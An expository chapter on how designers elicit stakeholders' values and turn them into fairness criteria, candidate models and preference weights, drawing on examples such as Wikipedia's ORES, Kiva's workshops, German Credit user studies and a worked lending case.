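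The researchers expected different groups to emphasise different values. They found no obvious conflicts between groups, but the values themselves conflicted. For example, ORES's developers chose not to use warnings and other reactions to an editor as a feature. Halfaker didn't want to judge edits by people's "rap sheets", but he estimated that this choice almost doubled reviewers' work. Undoing bad edits within seconds reduces maintenance work but can discourage someone who made an honest mistake.

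Halfaker also wanted outsiders to experiment with ORES. One developer built a bot for Spanish Wikipedia that undid any edit ORES scored as more likely than not to be vandalism. At that threshold, 75% of the edits the model flagged weren't vandalism, and the bot ran for weeks because the community couldn't turn it off.

The groups may seem to agree partly because of who took part. Smith and colleagues found newcomers especially hard to recruit, and newcomers have the most to lose from a filter that is too strict. The researchers made 25 design recommendations but left negotiating trade-offs to future work, suggesting that Wikipedia could adapt its existing dispute-resolution procedures for this.

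### A standard, a map and an agreement

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7000 in 2021 for organisations that want a documented process. A team first describes how people will use the proposed system and in what setting. Engineers and managers then consult selected stakeholders about its likely benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it might breach. They rank the resulting values, write requirements for them, and check the design for risks to them. Developers can follow the ranking when values conflict, but the standard doesn't set the order. A lender could follow every step and still put profit above applicants' privacy, although it would have to record that choice.

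In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022), Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues take eleven values from AI ethics documents and arrange them in a circle, with related values side by side and competing values opposite each other.

| Side of the circle | Values | Opposite side | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Privacy, security, performance | Openness | Transparency, explainability |
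| Universalism | Respect for public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Individual empowerment | Contestability, human control, human agency |

In the framework by Yurrita and colleagues, a team picks the values that matter for its project, chooses criteria for each, and decides what would count as evidence that the system meets them. It then works out who should join the discussion and how to explain the evidence to them. In the researchers' example, a team building a model for life insurance applications picks privacy and explainability. These can conflict because some methods explain a decision by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical information. The team can see this conflict in advance on the framework's map of values. The researchers acknowledge that better communication won't resolve it by itself, and that they still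 need to test the framework in different settings.

The map is less useful for disagreements about fairness metrics. A lender usually can't satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the map doesn't show them as opposites because both fall under "fairness".

Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, propose a Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness that lasts for a model's whole life. The development team first studies the setting and likely risks, then brings in representatives of everyone affected, including vulnerable groups. Together they agree on fairness objectives and decide whether they need AI. If they don't, the project should stop. Otherwise, the team documents users' needs, recruits a diverse staff, designs the system with stakeholders, and checks the data, the model and the tests for bias. After launch, it publishes indicators of the model's effects, asks stakeholders for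 feedback and revisits the objectives.

Curto and Comim want agreements that every stakeholder can accept, and suggest that teams seek expert advice on imbalances of power, but they give no rule for resolving a deadlock. They say the outcome should at least satisfy demographic parity, which settles one of the most disputed questions before the stakeholders meet. In the earlier lending example, equal approval rates meant at least 300 defaults in group B, which some participants might reasonably reject. Nobody had tested the process in practice when Curto and Comim proposed it.

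| Framework | What goes in | Who does what | What comes out | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design | A value, a technology or a setting | Designers analyse, interview and test | Defined values and a revised design | Designers seek a design that serves both values, then stakeholders talk |
| Value dams and flows | Proposed features | Stakeholders rate them and designers apply percentages | Features to avoid or add | Strong opposition outweighs popularity |
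| Value-sensitive algorithm design, as used on Wikipedia | Interviews about an algorithm | Researchers interpret and the community comments | Shared values, tensions and recommendations | No procedure |
| IEEE 7000 | A description of the system's intended use | Engineers and managers consult stakeholders | Ranked values and requirements | The ranking guides the design |
| Circular value map | Eleven values from ethics documents | The team picks values and evidence, and stakeholders discuss them | Criteria, evidence and ways to explain it | Discussion, with no rule for ending it |
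| Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness | A study of the setting and its risks | The team runs the process and stakeholders agree objectives | Published objectives and trade-offs | Stakeholders seek agreement, with no rule for deadlock |

Only value dams and flows turns people's answers directly into a result. IEEE 7000 requires a ranking, but people must still argue over it, and the other frameworks help people find conflicts but give no method for settling them. One argument for leaving conflicts unresolved is that a researcher who resolved them would take the decision away from stakeholders. In practice, though, whoever builds the system often decides by default, as ORES's developers did when they left out warnings.

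### The Kiva workshops

Kiva is an American non-profit through which people lend money, most often $25 at a time. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million people in 79 countries. Its recommender system influences which borrowers lenders see, and therefore who gets funded. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with Kiva's staff to find out what fairness should mean for this system and how Kiva could monitor it.

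Nine employees from five departments took part between December 2024 and June 2025. Some worked on engineering or design, while others dealt with the local organisations that support borrowers. There were three workshops of two to four people, each with two one-hour sessions on Zoom. Participants began by describing a time at work when they had worried about fairness. In the first session they designed search results for a new lender with no history on the site, and in the second they designed personalised emails for existing lenders. In both sessions, they listed everything that could affect fairness, picked the three most important factors, and predicted how prioritising each would affect borrowers, lenders and local partners. They also discussed what success and failure would look like, and which choices would help lenders most at borrowers' expense, or the reverse.

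The researchers sorted the results using organisational justice theory, which separates how people are treated, how decisions come about and who gets what.

| Kind of justice | Trade-offs staff described | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional (treatment) | Emotional appeal or less bias; more context or less overload | Borrowers' age and gender; emotion in photos; depth and quality of information |
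| Procedural (process) | Kiva promoting loans or lenders choosing freely; a broad or a focused selection | Loan category, amount and time left; share of users who search rather than follow recommendations; users' views of the algorithms |
| Distributive (outcomes) | Measured results or perceived fairness | Lender's risk against borrower's benefit; feedback on whether people think the results are fair |

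Most of these indicators are not standard fairness metrics. One participant pointed out that a clear photo of a smiling face attracts lenders, which is unfair to borrowers without one. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the page, as farmers' markets rotate their stalls. A third worried about Kiva "playing God" by deciding which loans deserved attention, and wanted lenders to be able to choose between browsing for themselves and accepting Kiva's suggestions.

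Each workshop agreed on three key indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, meaning the number of lenders who become repeat users, and funding rates for loans that were about to expire or nearly funded. But participants couldn't combine the indicators into an overall judgement, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One participant suggested giving each factor a weight, watching the results and adjusting. The researchers plan a dashboard to support these discussions, but haven't proposed a rule for ending them.

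No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers in dozens of countries raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. Their absence makes the popularity of lender conversion hard to interpret. Staff argued that lenders who keep coming back will fund more borrowers, which is plausible, but conversion also measures Kiva's success. A borrower whose loan never gets funded might not consider conversion a measure of fairness.

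### From a remark to a requirement

Suppose the lender interviews a market trader whose application its model rejected. She says that she has paid her rent on time for six years and that nobody could tell her what she had done wrong. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once, so the interviewer asks why she wants to know. She replies that the lender may have made a mistake, and that she could bring her rent book. The interviewer asks why that matters, and she says that a computer shouldn't have the last word on whether she is reliable.

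| Step | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Remark | "Nobody could tell me what I'd done wrong." |
| Harm | She can't check or correct the grounds for her refusal |
| Value | Contestability: people can challenge a decision and get it changed |
| Another party's value | Security: the fraud team fears that detailed reasons will help people fake applications |
| Tension | The more precise the reasons, the easier they are both to challenge and to exploit |
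| Requirement | Within five working days of a refusal, the lender names the main factors the applicant can check, without giving weights or cut-offs. A loan officer who can reverse the decision reviews any new evidence, including rent records |

Without the follow-up questions, the team might have recorded the value as transparency and only sent her an explanation. She would have known why the lender refused her but had no way to get the decision changed. Another analyst might have focused on the rent and added rent payments to the model, which could have helped her and many others, but the computer would still have made the final decision. The team should therefore show her the requirement and ask whether it would have solved her problem. It should also ask the fraud team whether the reasons still reveal too much.

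A requirement this specific can also clash with others. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso et al., 2026) links values to goals and then to rules that software can check for contradictions. In a test on a design for a network of medical sensors, the software found that one rule could require monitoring while another forbade it. This could happen if a patient limited which readings the system could take while it was still tracking them outdoors.

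The lender could run the same kind of check. If a second rule bars staff from telling applicants anything during a fraud investigation, the two rules conflict whenever the model refuses someone under investigation. Software can find that conflict before launch, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority. Silva Junior and colleagues suggest treating some requirements, such as safety, as fixed and allowing trade-offs among others, such as privacy and fairness. A lender would have to treat part of fairness as fixed too, because discrimination law requires it.

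### What the methods take for granted

All these methods rely on people being able to express their values, at least with help. Friedman and colleagues warn that people hold many concepts they can't reflect on directly, so asking "What is privacy?" may reveal little. They recommend asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done. The Kiva workshops support this advice. Participants could design search results and choose indicators, but struggled when the researchers asked how to measure whether people felt fairly treated. One wasn't sure whether comparing how quickly similar loans got funded would measure fairness. The lender will probably learn more by showing applicants two sample refusal letters than by asking them to define respect.

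Designers must also interpret what people say accurately, and their own interests can bias them. Halfaker was both an interviewee and a co-author of the Wikipedia study, so his colleagues kept him out of the analysis and the writing of the results. Posting the draft publicly gave editors another chance to object. At Kiva, the facilitator checked notes with participants, but the participants were speaking for borrowers, who had no chance to correct them. Even when people state their views clearly, the design may not reflect them. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop its welfare model, and the city responded by removing features.

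Finally, a team that works from a ready-made list assumes the list fits its setting. Friedman and colleagues offer 13 values, including privacy, autonomy, courtesy and calmness, and say the list is incomplete. They believe some values are universal but take different forms in different cultures. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, keep some kinds of privacy without separate rooms. Yurrita and colleagues include explainability and contestability, which the older list lacks, but leave out accountability because they see it as a matter for the organisation rather than the model. Neither list includes Wikipedia editors' wish for tools that support their different ways of working.

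Lists are still useful for catching omissions. The insurance team in Yurrita and colleagues' example initially thought of fairness and human control, and might never have considered privacy without the map. But people who see a list first may just choose from it. The lender would do better to interview applicants first, write down their values in their own words, and only then use a list to check for any they missed.

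## Turning values into criteria and candidate models

Once the lender has a list of what applicants value, its developers need criteria they can test. A criterion states a value precisely enough that anyone with the same data would reach the same result. "Don't hold it against me that I'm foreign" is a clear complaint, but two engineers could test it in different ways and get opposite answers. Some values never become criteria for a model. The market trader who wanted a person to review the decision to refuse her needs an appeals process, which the lender can offer whichever model it uses.

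To turn the complaint about foreigners into a criterion, someone has to choose a feature, such as foreign-worker status, and say which groups to compare. They then pick a metric and a threshold. If they pick equal opportunity and three percentage points, the criterion is that, among applicants who would repay, the approval rates of foreign workers and others differ by at most three points. Finally, they rank this criterion against the others and decide whether a model that fails it can still pass overall.

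AI experts usually make these choices. Two studies from 2026 handed them to people without AI training.

### How 26 people chose criteria

For *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people through social media and university channels, and analysed the choices of 26. Each person spent nearly two hours with a researcher, thinking aloud while judging a credit-rating model. The model, trained on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each, correctly rated 76% of the 200 test applicants. The researchers didn't tell participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to call a system fairer when it favours them.

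Participants spent about 20 minutes choosing and ranking the features they wanted to protect. The researchers' software let them look up individual applicants, see how features were related and check how much each feature influenced the model. Participants then spent about 55 minutes on metrics and thresholds. The software described the eight metrics from the lending table in plain language, with their strengths and weaknesses, and showed the applicants behind each figure. Participants could also describe their own metrics, which the researcher wrote down. In the last ten minutes, the researcher pointed out that metrics can conflict and let participants change their rankings.

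People chose about six features each. Gender and foreign-worker status got 21 votes each and age got 20, which matches what experts usually check in this dataset. But 15 people wanted to protect applicants without a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. One participant called the telephone feature "nonsense". Loan size was the only feature nobody picked.

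Participants settled on 128 feature-metric pairs. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a metric of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics experts use most. Twenty people used different metrics for different features. For example, one picked consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender, and a combination of two metrics for loan purpose.

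Most thresholds were strict compared with the 10% or 20% that experts commonly accept. People who applied equalized odds to foreign workers allowed an average gap of 3.2%, and those who applied counterfactual fairness to age allowed 6%. Exceptions included one person who accepted 40% on every criterion.

All 26 participants finished the tasks, but nine said the metrics took a lot of time and effort to understand, and three found the software overloaded with information. On average, participants rated its usability 62 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68. All but one had a university degree and most were under 30, so a lender's own applicants might find the work harder. Ten participants also changed their priorities during the session, which suggests that a quick survey would have recorded some opinions that people would soon revise.

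The researchers left four of the 30 people out of the analysis because the software could only measure results, and these four judged fairness by whether the model used the right information about someone's ability to repay.

### How 18 people built their own

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, allowed for that view. They worked with 18 people and the same credit data, in individual sessions of about 95 minutes. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them cards explaining the eight metrics, as examples of how to measure an idea.

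Participants then built criteria with software that had four parts. They could apply an existing metric to groups they defined; combine several metrics using "and", "or", an order of priority, or weights; write a new comparison of outcomes; or set rules for how the model used each feature. If participants couldn't express an idea in the software, they described or sketched it and a researcher wrote the code on the spot. Everyone could then see whether the model met the criteria.

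Most people started by reading through the features and asking whom each might harm. Thirteen imagined other people's situations, and five drew on their own, including a woman who believed a lender had once refused her because she was an immigrant. Participants also divided people into groups differently from experts, who usually split age at 25 in this dataset. One participant protected both people under 25 and people over 65.

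The 18 people produced 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers and others are equally likely to get a good rating |
| Several existing metrics together | 8 | Changing someone's gender never changes their rating, and men and women get good ratings at the same rate |
| A new comparison of outcomes | 6 | Among people with bad credit and loans of up to 24 months, foreign workers and others are equally likely to get a good rating |
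| A rule about how the model works | 18 | Credit history and savings count, gender and age have no influence, and credit history matters more than anything else |

Participants had therefore defined 32 of the 47 criteria themselves, though many of these were not especially novel. Eight combined existing metrics, ten only banned certain features, and three used the false negative rate, a standard metric that the cards had left out. Still, 17 of the 18 people wanted at least one criterion that a list of eight metrics couldn't supply.

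Thirteen people also set priorities among their criteria. Eight of them required a model to meet a certain number of criteria, and two of those eight required it to meet every one. The other five cared only about their top criteria. Two people rejected a single threshold. One wanted to call a model fair if it met at least 80% of the conditions and partly fair if it met 70 to 79%.

Participants understood the material well, averaging 89 out of 100 on a test afterwards. They rated the overall workload at 7 out of 21 and the mental demand at 12. Some had trouble saying what fairness meant to them. They also had a researcher beside them throughout, which a lender could offer to a panel but not to thousands of applicants.

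### What a formula can lose

A model can satisfy a criterion and still do what the person who wrote the criterion objected to. The ten criteria that banned features are the clearest case. Someone who bans gender probably wants women to be treated fairly. But as in the red-car example, a model that doesn't use gender could satisfy the ban and still refuse far more women who would have repaid.

Counterfactual fairness, the most popular choice among the 26, has a similar problem. The study's software used the looser version, which changes an applicant's gender but leaves the rest of the file unchanged. Participants who thought that being a woman had also affected an applicant's job or savings needed the stricter version, which adjusts those too.

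The scoring can also distort what people mean. For rules about how a model works, the software used by Luo and colleagues calculated the share that the model obeyed. Suppose someone writes five rules, one of which bans any influence from gender, and sets a threshold of 25%. A model that breaks only the gender rule scores 80%, so the software labels it fair, even though the participant may have meant that rule as an absolute ban.

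Thresholds are hard to compare across metrics. A 5% threshold for equal opportunity allows a five-point gap between groups. For counterfactual fairness, the same threshold allows 10 of the 200 test applicants to get a different rating when their gender changes. Strict thresholds are also nearly meaningless for small groups. One comparison in the study of 26 people covered 81 men and 15 women who had held their jobs for more than four years. A different rating for one woman would have changed the women's rate by almost seven points. When a group had no members, the researchers in the criteria-building study generated artificial applicants, so the result was based partly on invented data.

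In the extreme case, a model can meet a fairness criterion by ignoring its inputs, which also makes it useless for prediction. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (2025) describes a cluster of such models, which averaged 0.96 on a parity score but only 0.55 on a measure of predictive skill where 0.5 is chance.

A lender can catch many of these problems by showing people a model that passes their criterion and asking whether they still object to anything it does. If the person who banned the use of gender sees that the model refuses many more creditworthy women than men, she can add a second criterion. The lender could also ask which rules are absolute before combining them into a score.

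### Building a menu of models

The people in both studies judged one finished model. They could say they would accept a gap of at most 3%, but they couldn't see who would gain or lose loans if the lender met that limit. To show them, developers have to train several models and compare the results.

Developers keep the fixed conditions, such as legal bans, and train models in different ways. They can set a constraint, such as "the most profitable model with a gap of at most five points", or give each goal a weight and train for the best total. They can also change the features or the cut-offs. They test every model on applicants whose records they didn't use in training.

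Next, the developers drop any model that another model beats on at least one goal and matches or beats on all the others. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, or at least the part of it that the developers have found.

Suppose the lender has the same 2,000 applicants as before. Group A has 500 people who would repay and group B has 200. The lender earns £1,000 from each repaid loan and loses £2,000 on each default. Its developers train five models.

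| Model | Profit | Good borrowers refused | Gap in approval rates among good borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | £315,000 | 155 | 25 points | 115 |
| Halfway | £290,000 | 150 | 12 points | 130 |
| Equal chances | £280,000 | 140 | 0 points | 140 |
| Cautious | £270,000 | 350 | 14 points | 40 |
| No postcodes | £257,000 | 173 | 13 points | 135 |

Equal chances beats both Cautious and No postcodes on profit, refusals and the gap. Stakeholders who care only about these three goals therefore have no reason to choose either of those models, however they weight the goals.

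Now suppose a debt adviser points out that defaults ruin people, so having fewer defaults becomes a fourth goal. The Cautious model has by far the fewest defaults, so it returns to the frontier. The No postcodes model stays off because Halfway is better on all four goals. Adding a goal can bring models back, but it can't remove any already on the frontier unless they were exactly tied with another model on the earlier goals. With enough goals, almost every model is on the frontier, and the method no longer narrows the choice.

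Developers should also be careful with near ties. Halfway's gap is only one point smaller than that of No postcodes, a difference of two people in group B. A new sample of applicants could easily reverse that difference, but would be less likely to reverse the difference in profit.

The remaining options are easier to understand as consequences for people than as metrics, and stakeholders can then debate them without knowing what a true positive rate is. Under Single cut-off, the lender refuses 80 of the 200 good borrowers in group B and 75 of the 500 in group A. Under Equal chances, it refuses 40 in group B and 100 in group A. Switching from Single cut-off to Equal chances gives loans to 40 more good borrowers in group B and 25 fewer in group A, adds 25 defaults and costs the lender £35,000.

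*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents a similar menu for a bank, showing the expected benefits to men and women alongside the bank's own. It suggests that stakeholders may prefer options in the middle of the frontier, but it offers no principled way to choose one. The menu only keeps them from choosing an option that is worse for everyone by their own standards.

### Why the search method matters

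Weights are convenient, but they can miss options. In the lending example, no set of weights on profit, refusals and the gap would select Halfway. Suppose the lender judges a random 48% of applicants with Single cut-off and the rest with Equal chances. On average, it would make £296,800, refuse 147 good borrowers and have a 12-point gap. This mixture has the same gap as Halfway, with a higher profit and fewer refusals. Whatever the weights, the mixture's total lies between the totals of its two models, so one of them always scores at least as well as the mixture and beats Halfway. A developer who searched only with weights would never show people Halfway, even though some might prefer it to a lottery.

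Lotteries can widen the choice of candidate models. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) used the German Credit data to compare fixed cut-offs with rules that involve chance, measuring the lender's expected profit and the benefit to applicants in different groups. When fairness meant equal benefit across groups, the rules that involved chance gave a smaller gap between groups for the same profit. An applicant might reasonably object that chance is a poor reason for refusing a loan. If participants rule out lotteries, developers should record this as a fixed condition.

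The same study shows why the choice of measures matters. Gupta and colleagues first found the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity, then checked how those models would affect the lender and applicants. Many were poor choices because other models offered more profit, more fairness or both. Accuracy treats a default and a wrongful refusal as equal errors, although their costs differ.

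The lender's loss of profit also depended on how people defined fairness. With separate cut-offs for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit while improving the position of the worst-off group. Closing the gap between groups completely left it with less than 75%. Gupta and colleagues therefore want stakeholders to see the trade-offs before they set a constraint. But people who see the lender's costs first may lower their standards to fit, so it makes sense to record those standards before showing the trade-offs and let people revise them afterwards.

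### Weighting eight kinds of fairness

Rahman and colleagues built a framework that lets stakeholders weight up to eight fairness metrics and then trains a model to balance them against accuracy. Each metric divides the model's scores for a disadvantaged group by its scores for an advantaged one, so 1 means equality and 0.8 corresponds to the 80% rule. The eight metrics come from three choices with two options each.

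| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to compare | Group: average scores of whole groups | Individual: pairs of similar people from different groups |
| How to treat existing gaps | Infra-marginal: accept them, and compare people of similar merit | Intersectional: treat them as unjust, and don't require groups to have similar merit |
| Whose results count | Outcome: everyone's | Equality of opportunity: only those of people who truly qualify |

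To find similar people, the framework estimates each person's merit from a feature that the developers consider fair, such as credit history. It then pairs each member of the smaller group with the closest match in the larger one. For the version that is both individual and intersectional, it first raises the disadvantaged group's merit scores until the two groups have the same average. *Towards A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the framework with four metrics, explains that the Apple Card inspired the matching. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although they shared their assets and had similar credit scores.

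Training then looks for the model that minimises this quantity:

average prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

Each R is one of the eight ratios, and each w is the weight that stakeholders give it. The number λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. At λ = 0, fairness doesn't count, and the developers get an ordinary model.

Rahman and colleagues tested the framework on four datasets, including an American survey of healthcare use. The model had to predict who would make at least ten medical visits in a year, and they compared results for white and non-white patients. An ordinary model was correct about 86.6% of the time, with fairness ratios between 0.50 and 0.71. The researchers then imagined two stakeholders. Healthcare providers wanted similar predictions for similar patients who actually needed frequent care. Public health officials wanted equal average scores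 for the two groups, whatever their needs.

| Weight on providers' metric / officials' metric | Providers' ratio | Officials' ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.91 | Not reported | 82.3% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 10% / 90% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |
| 0% / 100% | Not reported | 0.96 | 84.6% |

None of the three mixed models beats another on every criterion, so stakeholders should be offered all three. The models barely differ in accuracy, and the main conflict is between the two kinds of fairness. Equal weights don't produce equal concessions. Under the 50/50 model, the providers' ratio is 0.10 worse than the best they could get alone, while the officials' is only 0.03 worse. Stakeholders who agree to "split it down the middle" should therefore look at the results before they accept the weights.

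Rahman and colleagues call the compromises in this dataset comparatively mild, which is true of accuracy, but the providers' ratio falls below 0.8 when the officials' metric gets 90% of the weight. The results on the other datasets are less helpful. The German Credit results were unstable, with only 1,000 records. On the COMPAS data, the ordinary model was right 96.6% of the time, which seems too high for predicting reoffending and may mean that one of the model's features revealed the outcome.

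These ratios can also hide unequal decisions, because they compare average scores. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a 50% chance of repaying. In the other group, it gives half the people 20% and half 80%. Both groups average 50%, so the group ratio is a perfect 1. But if the lender sets a cut-off of 60%, it approves nobody in the first group and half of the second.

### Who controls the menu

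Stakeholders may be able to choose any candidate model and still have little influence, because developers have already decided which models to offer. In the healthcare example, Rahman and colleagues chose the feature that measured merit, divided patients into white and non-white, picked the values of λ, and rejected any model that lost more than five points of accuracy when they looked for each stakeholder's best one. They also inferred what providers and officials wanted from published research and haven't yet tested the framework with real stakeholders. All of this is reasonable in an experiment, but a lender that did the same would be making several disputed decisions on its applicants' behalf.

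The choice of a "fair" feature matters most. If the lender matches people on credit history, it compares the market trader with other people with thin credit files. She complained that six years of rent payments counted for nothing, but by matching this way the lender treats her thin file as a fair measure of her merit.

Limits that look technical can also decide the outcome. If the lender drops every model that earns less than £285,000, applicants see only Single cut-off and Halfway. Halfway then looks like the generous option, although Equal chances would have closed the gap at a cost of another £10,000 in profit. A profit floor may be justified, but applicants can only challenge it if they know about it.

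Someone also has to decide whose criteria the developers try to meet. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could use the most popular pairs of features and metrics, with the most common thresholds, but warn that popular choices can reflect biases in society. In their study, choosing by popularity would have protected foreign workers, but it might have left out someone whose main concern was how the model treated people with existing debts.

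The menu may also lack what people want most. A frontier based on profit and error rates doesn't show whether a model follows the rules that 12 of the 18 people wrote about how it should work. Developers can add those rules as fixed conditions or list which models follow them. A frontier made up only of models also leaves out the option of not using one, which is what Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted the city to do. To include that option, the lender should add its current loan officers to the table and measure their decisions in the same way.

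Participants should be able to see the models the developers dropped and why, and ask for new ones. This takes little effort with a simple credit model. The model in the criteria-building study was fast enough to give people results during the session, so a lender using a similar one could try a participant's suggestion before the meeting ends.

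## Measuring what each person prefers

Once people have seen a menu of models, the lender needs to know how each person ranks the options. If someone's favourite turns out to be illegal or too expensive, the ranking shows what they would choose instead. Knowing the trade-offs behind a ranking can also help developers predict what someone would think of a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Four ways to ask

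| Method | Sample question | What people have to do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about metrics | Should men and women who would repay have equal approval rates? | Understand a statistical definition | Their reasons, and what they would give up for equality |
| Judging cases | Should these two applicants get the same decision? | Compare two files, feature by feature | Effects that appear only across many applicants |
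| Comparing options | Would you choose model x or model y? | Weigh the overall results of two models | Results that nobody described, and models that nobody built |
| Writing rules | How should the model decide? | Turn their views into instructions | Cases they didn't foresee |

Written rules are the easiest to inspect and argue about, and the 18 people who built their own criteria wrote many such rules. But developers can't tell from a rule like "credit history matters more than anything" how to treat the market trader, who has almost no credit history.

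Whichever method the lender uses, people may answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. To measure this difference, Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, proposed paying 1,000 online workers to transcribe handwriting and then asking them to vote on how to divide bonuses. Half would vote hypothetically, and half would know that one of their votes could decide their pay. The paper contains no results, but a lender could apply the idea by telling participants how their answers will affect the choice of model.

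### From choices to weights

People find it easier to choose between two models than to say exactly how much they care about defaults. A random utility model uses such choices to estimate their preferences numerically. It assumes that each person assigns every option a value, called its utility, which varies slightly each time they consider it.

Let x list one option's features, such as its approval gap and default rate, let y list the same features for another option, and let β list the weight the person gives each feature. Multiplying each feature in x by its weight and adding the results gives the first option's average utility, β·x. The utility the person feels on any occasion varies around that average, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1/2. The person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment.

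If the two utilities vary independently, the difference between them has an average of β·(x − y) and a variance of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ(β·(x − y))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. It is 50% when z is 0, about 84% when z is 1, and about 98% when z is 2. Procaccia (2026) teaches this version in a Harvard lecture on WeBuildAI, a project that used it to help distribute donated food.

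Suppose a participant's weights are −0.10 for each percentage point of approval gap and −0.25 for each percentage point of default rate. The weights are negative because she dislikes both approval gaps and defaults. Model x has a gap of 4 points and a default rate of 7%. Model y has a gap of 12 points and a default rate of 5%.

β·(x − y) = −0.10 × (4 − 12) − 0.25 × (7 − 5) = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30

Since Φ(0.30) is about 0.62, she has a 62% chance of choosing x. Her weights of 0.25 on defaults and 0.10 on the gap mean that she considers one point of defaults as bad as 2.5 points of gap. Model x's gap is 8 points smaller, which for her makes up for 3.2 extra points of defaults, so she would be equally likely to choose either model if x's default rate rose to 8.2%.

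The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because larger weights describe someone who chooses more consistently. If both weights were twice as large, she would make the same trade-off between gaps and defaults, but her chance of choosing x would rise to 73%.

The lender has to work out the weights from her answers. For any set of weights, the formula gives the probability of each answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of all her answers together, and a program searches for the weights that make it as high as possible. If she chooses x, a point of defaults probably matters less to her than four points of gap, but that one answer still leaves a wide range of possible weights. To narrow it, the lender has to ask about pairs with different trade-offs.

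The model also assumes that each extra point matters equally. If someone doesn't mind a gap of up to five points but won't accept a larger one, a program would average the two attitudes into one misleading weight.

### Choosing the next question

A lender can save people time by basing each question on their previous answers. Metric elicitation, which Hiranandani and colleagues introduced in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018), works this way. It assumes each person has a hidden metric, a formula for scoring models that they can't write down but can use to say which of two models is better.

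In a simplified search, the lender wants to know how many extra points of defaults the participant would accept to close a 10-point gap. With her weights, the true answer is four.

| Extra defaults offered | Her answer | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | No | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 points | Yes | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 points | Yes | 3.75 to 5 |
| 4.375 points | No | 3.75 to 4.375 |

The search starts with a range of 0 to 10. After four questions, the lender knows that she values one point of defaults at 2.3 to 2.7 points of gap.

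This only works if she answers consistently. Under the random utility model, with the weights above, she would give these four answers only about 11% of the time, because the later questions are close to ties. An early wrong answer also sends the search into the wrong half of the range. The lender should repeat some questions, or use the search to choose good questions and then fit the weights to all her answers.

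Hiranandani and colleagues search for the hidden metric using the properties of the confusion matrices that models can achieve. A confusion matrix is a table that counts each kind of right and wrong decision. They proved that the search needs few questions and is robust when the metric is a weighted sum of these counts, or one such sum divided by another.

*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) reports a small test with ten people. For each person, a search produced one weight for true positives and another for true negatives. One participant's weights were 0.875 and 0.125, so true positives counted seven times as much as true negatives. The researchers then asked each person 15 new questions. The fitted metric matched at least 13 of the answers for nine of the ten people, and all 15 for three. These are good results, but the researchers had no baseline. If most people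 simply preferred the model with more true positives, a much cruder method might have done almost as well.

*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the method to metrics that include fairness between groups. It allows the answers to come from an expert, a group of experts or a population of users, for example by showing different models to different users and comparing their reactions. But treating a population as one respondent can hide disagreements that the lender needs to know about. If applicants and loan officers have opposite priorities, a single set of weights may describe neither group.

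### What 12 people wanted from a child-protection model

Weights don't explain why someone prefers an option. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) tried to record the reasons too, using individual cases and direct questions about metrics. Since 2016, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The researchers built a simplified version that used synthetic data and labelled each case high-risk or low-risk.

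Their software had three screens. The first showed two cases side by side. The second arranged all the cases by similarity to a chosen case and let participants change how much each feature counted. The third compared the model's results across any groups participants wanted to examine.

Participants thought aloud during video interviews that lasted about 90 minutes each. They first compared pairs of cases without seeing the model's predictions, to avoid being influenced by them. For each pair, they said whether both cases should get the same label or one should take priority. The interviewer also asked whether a fair model had to meet three group criteria. Participants then looked at cases with the predictions, explored which cases were similar, and finally examined the results for groups.

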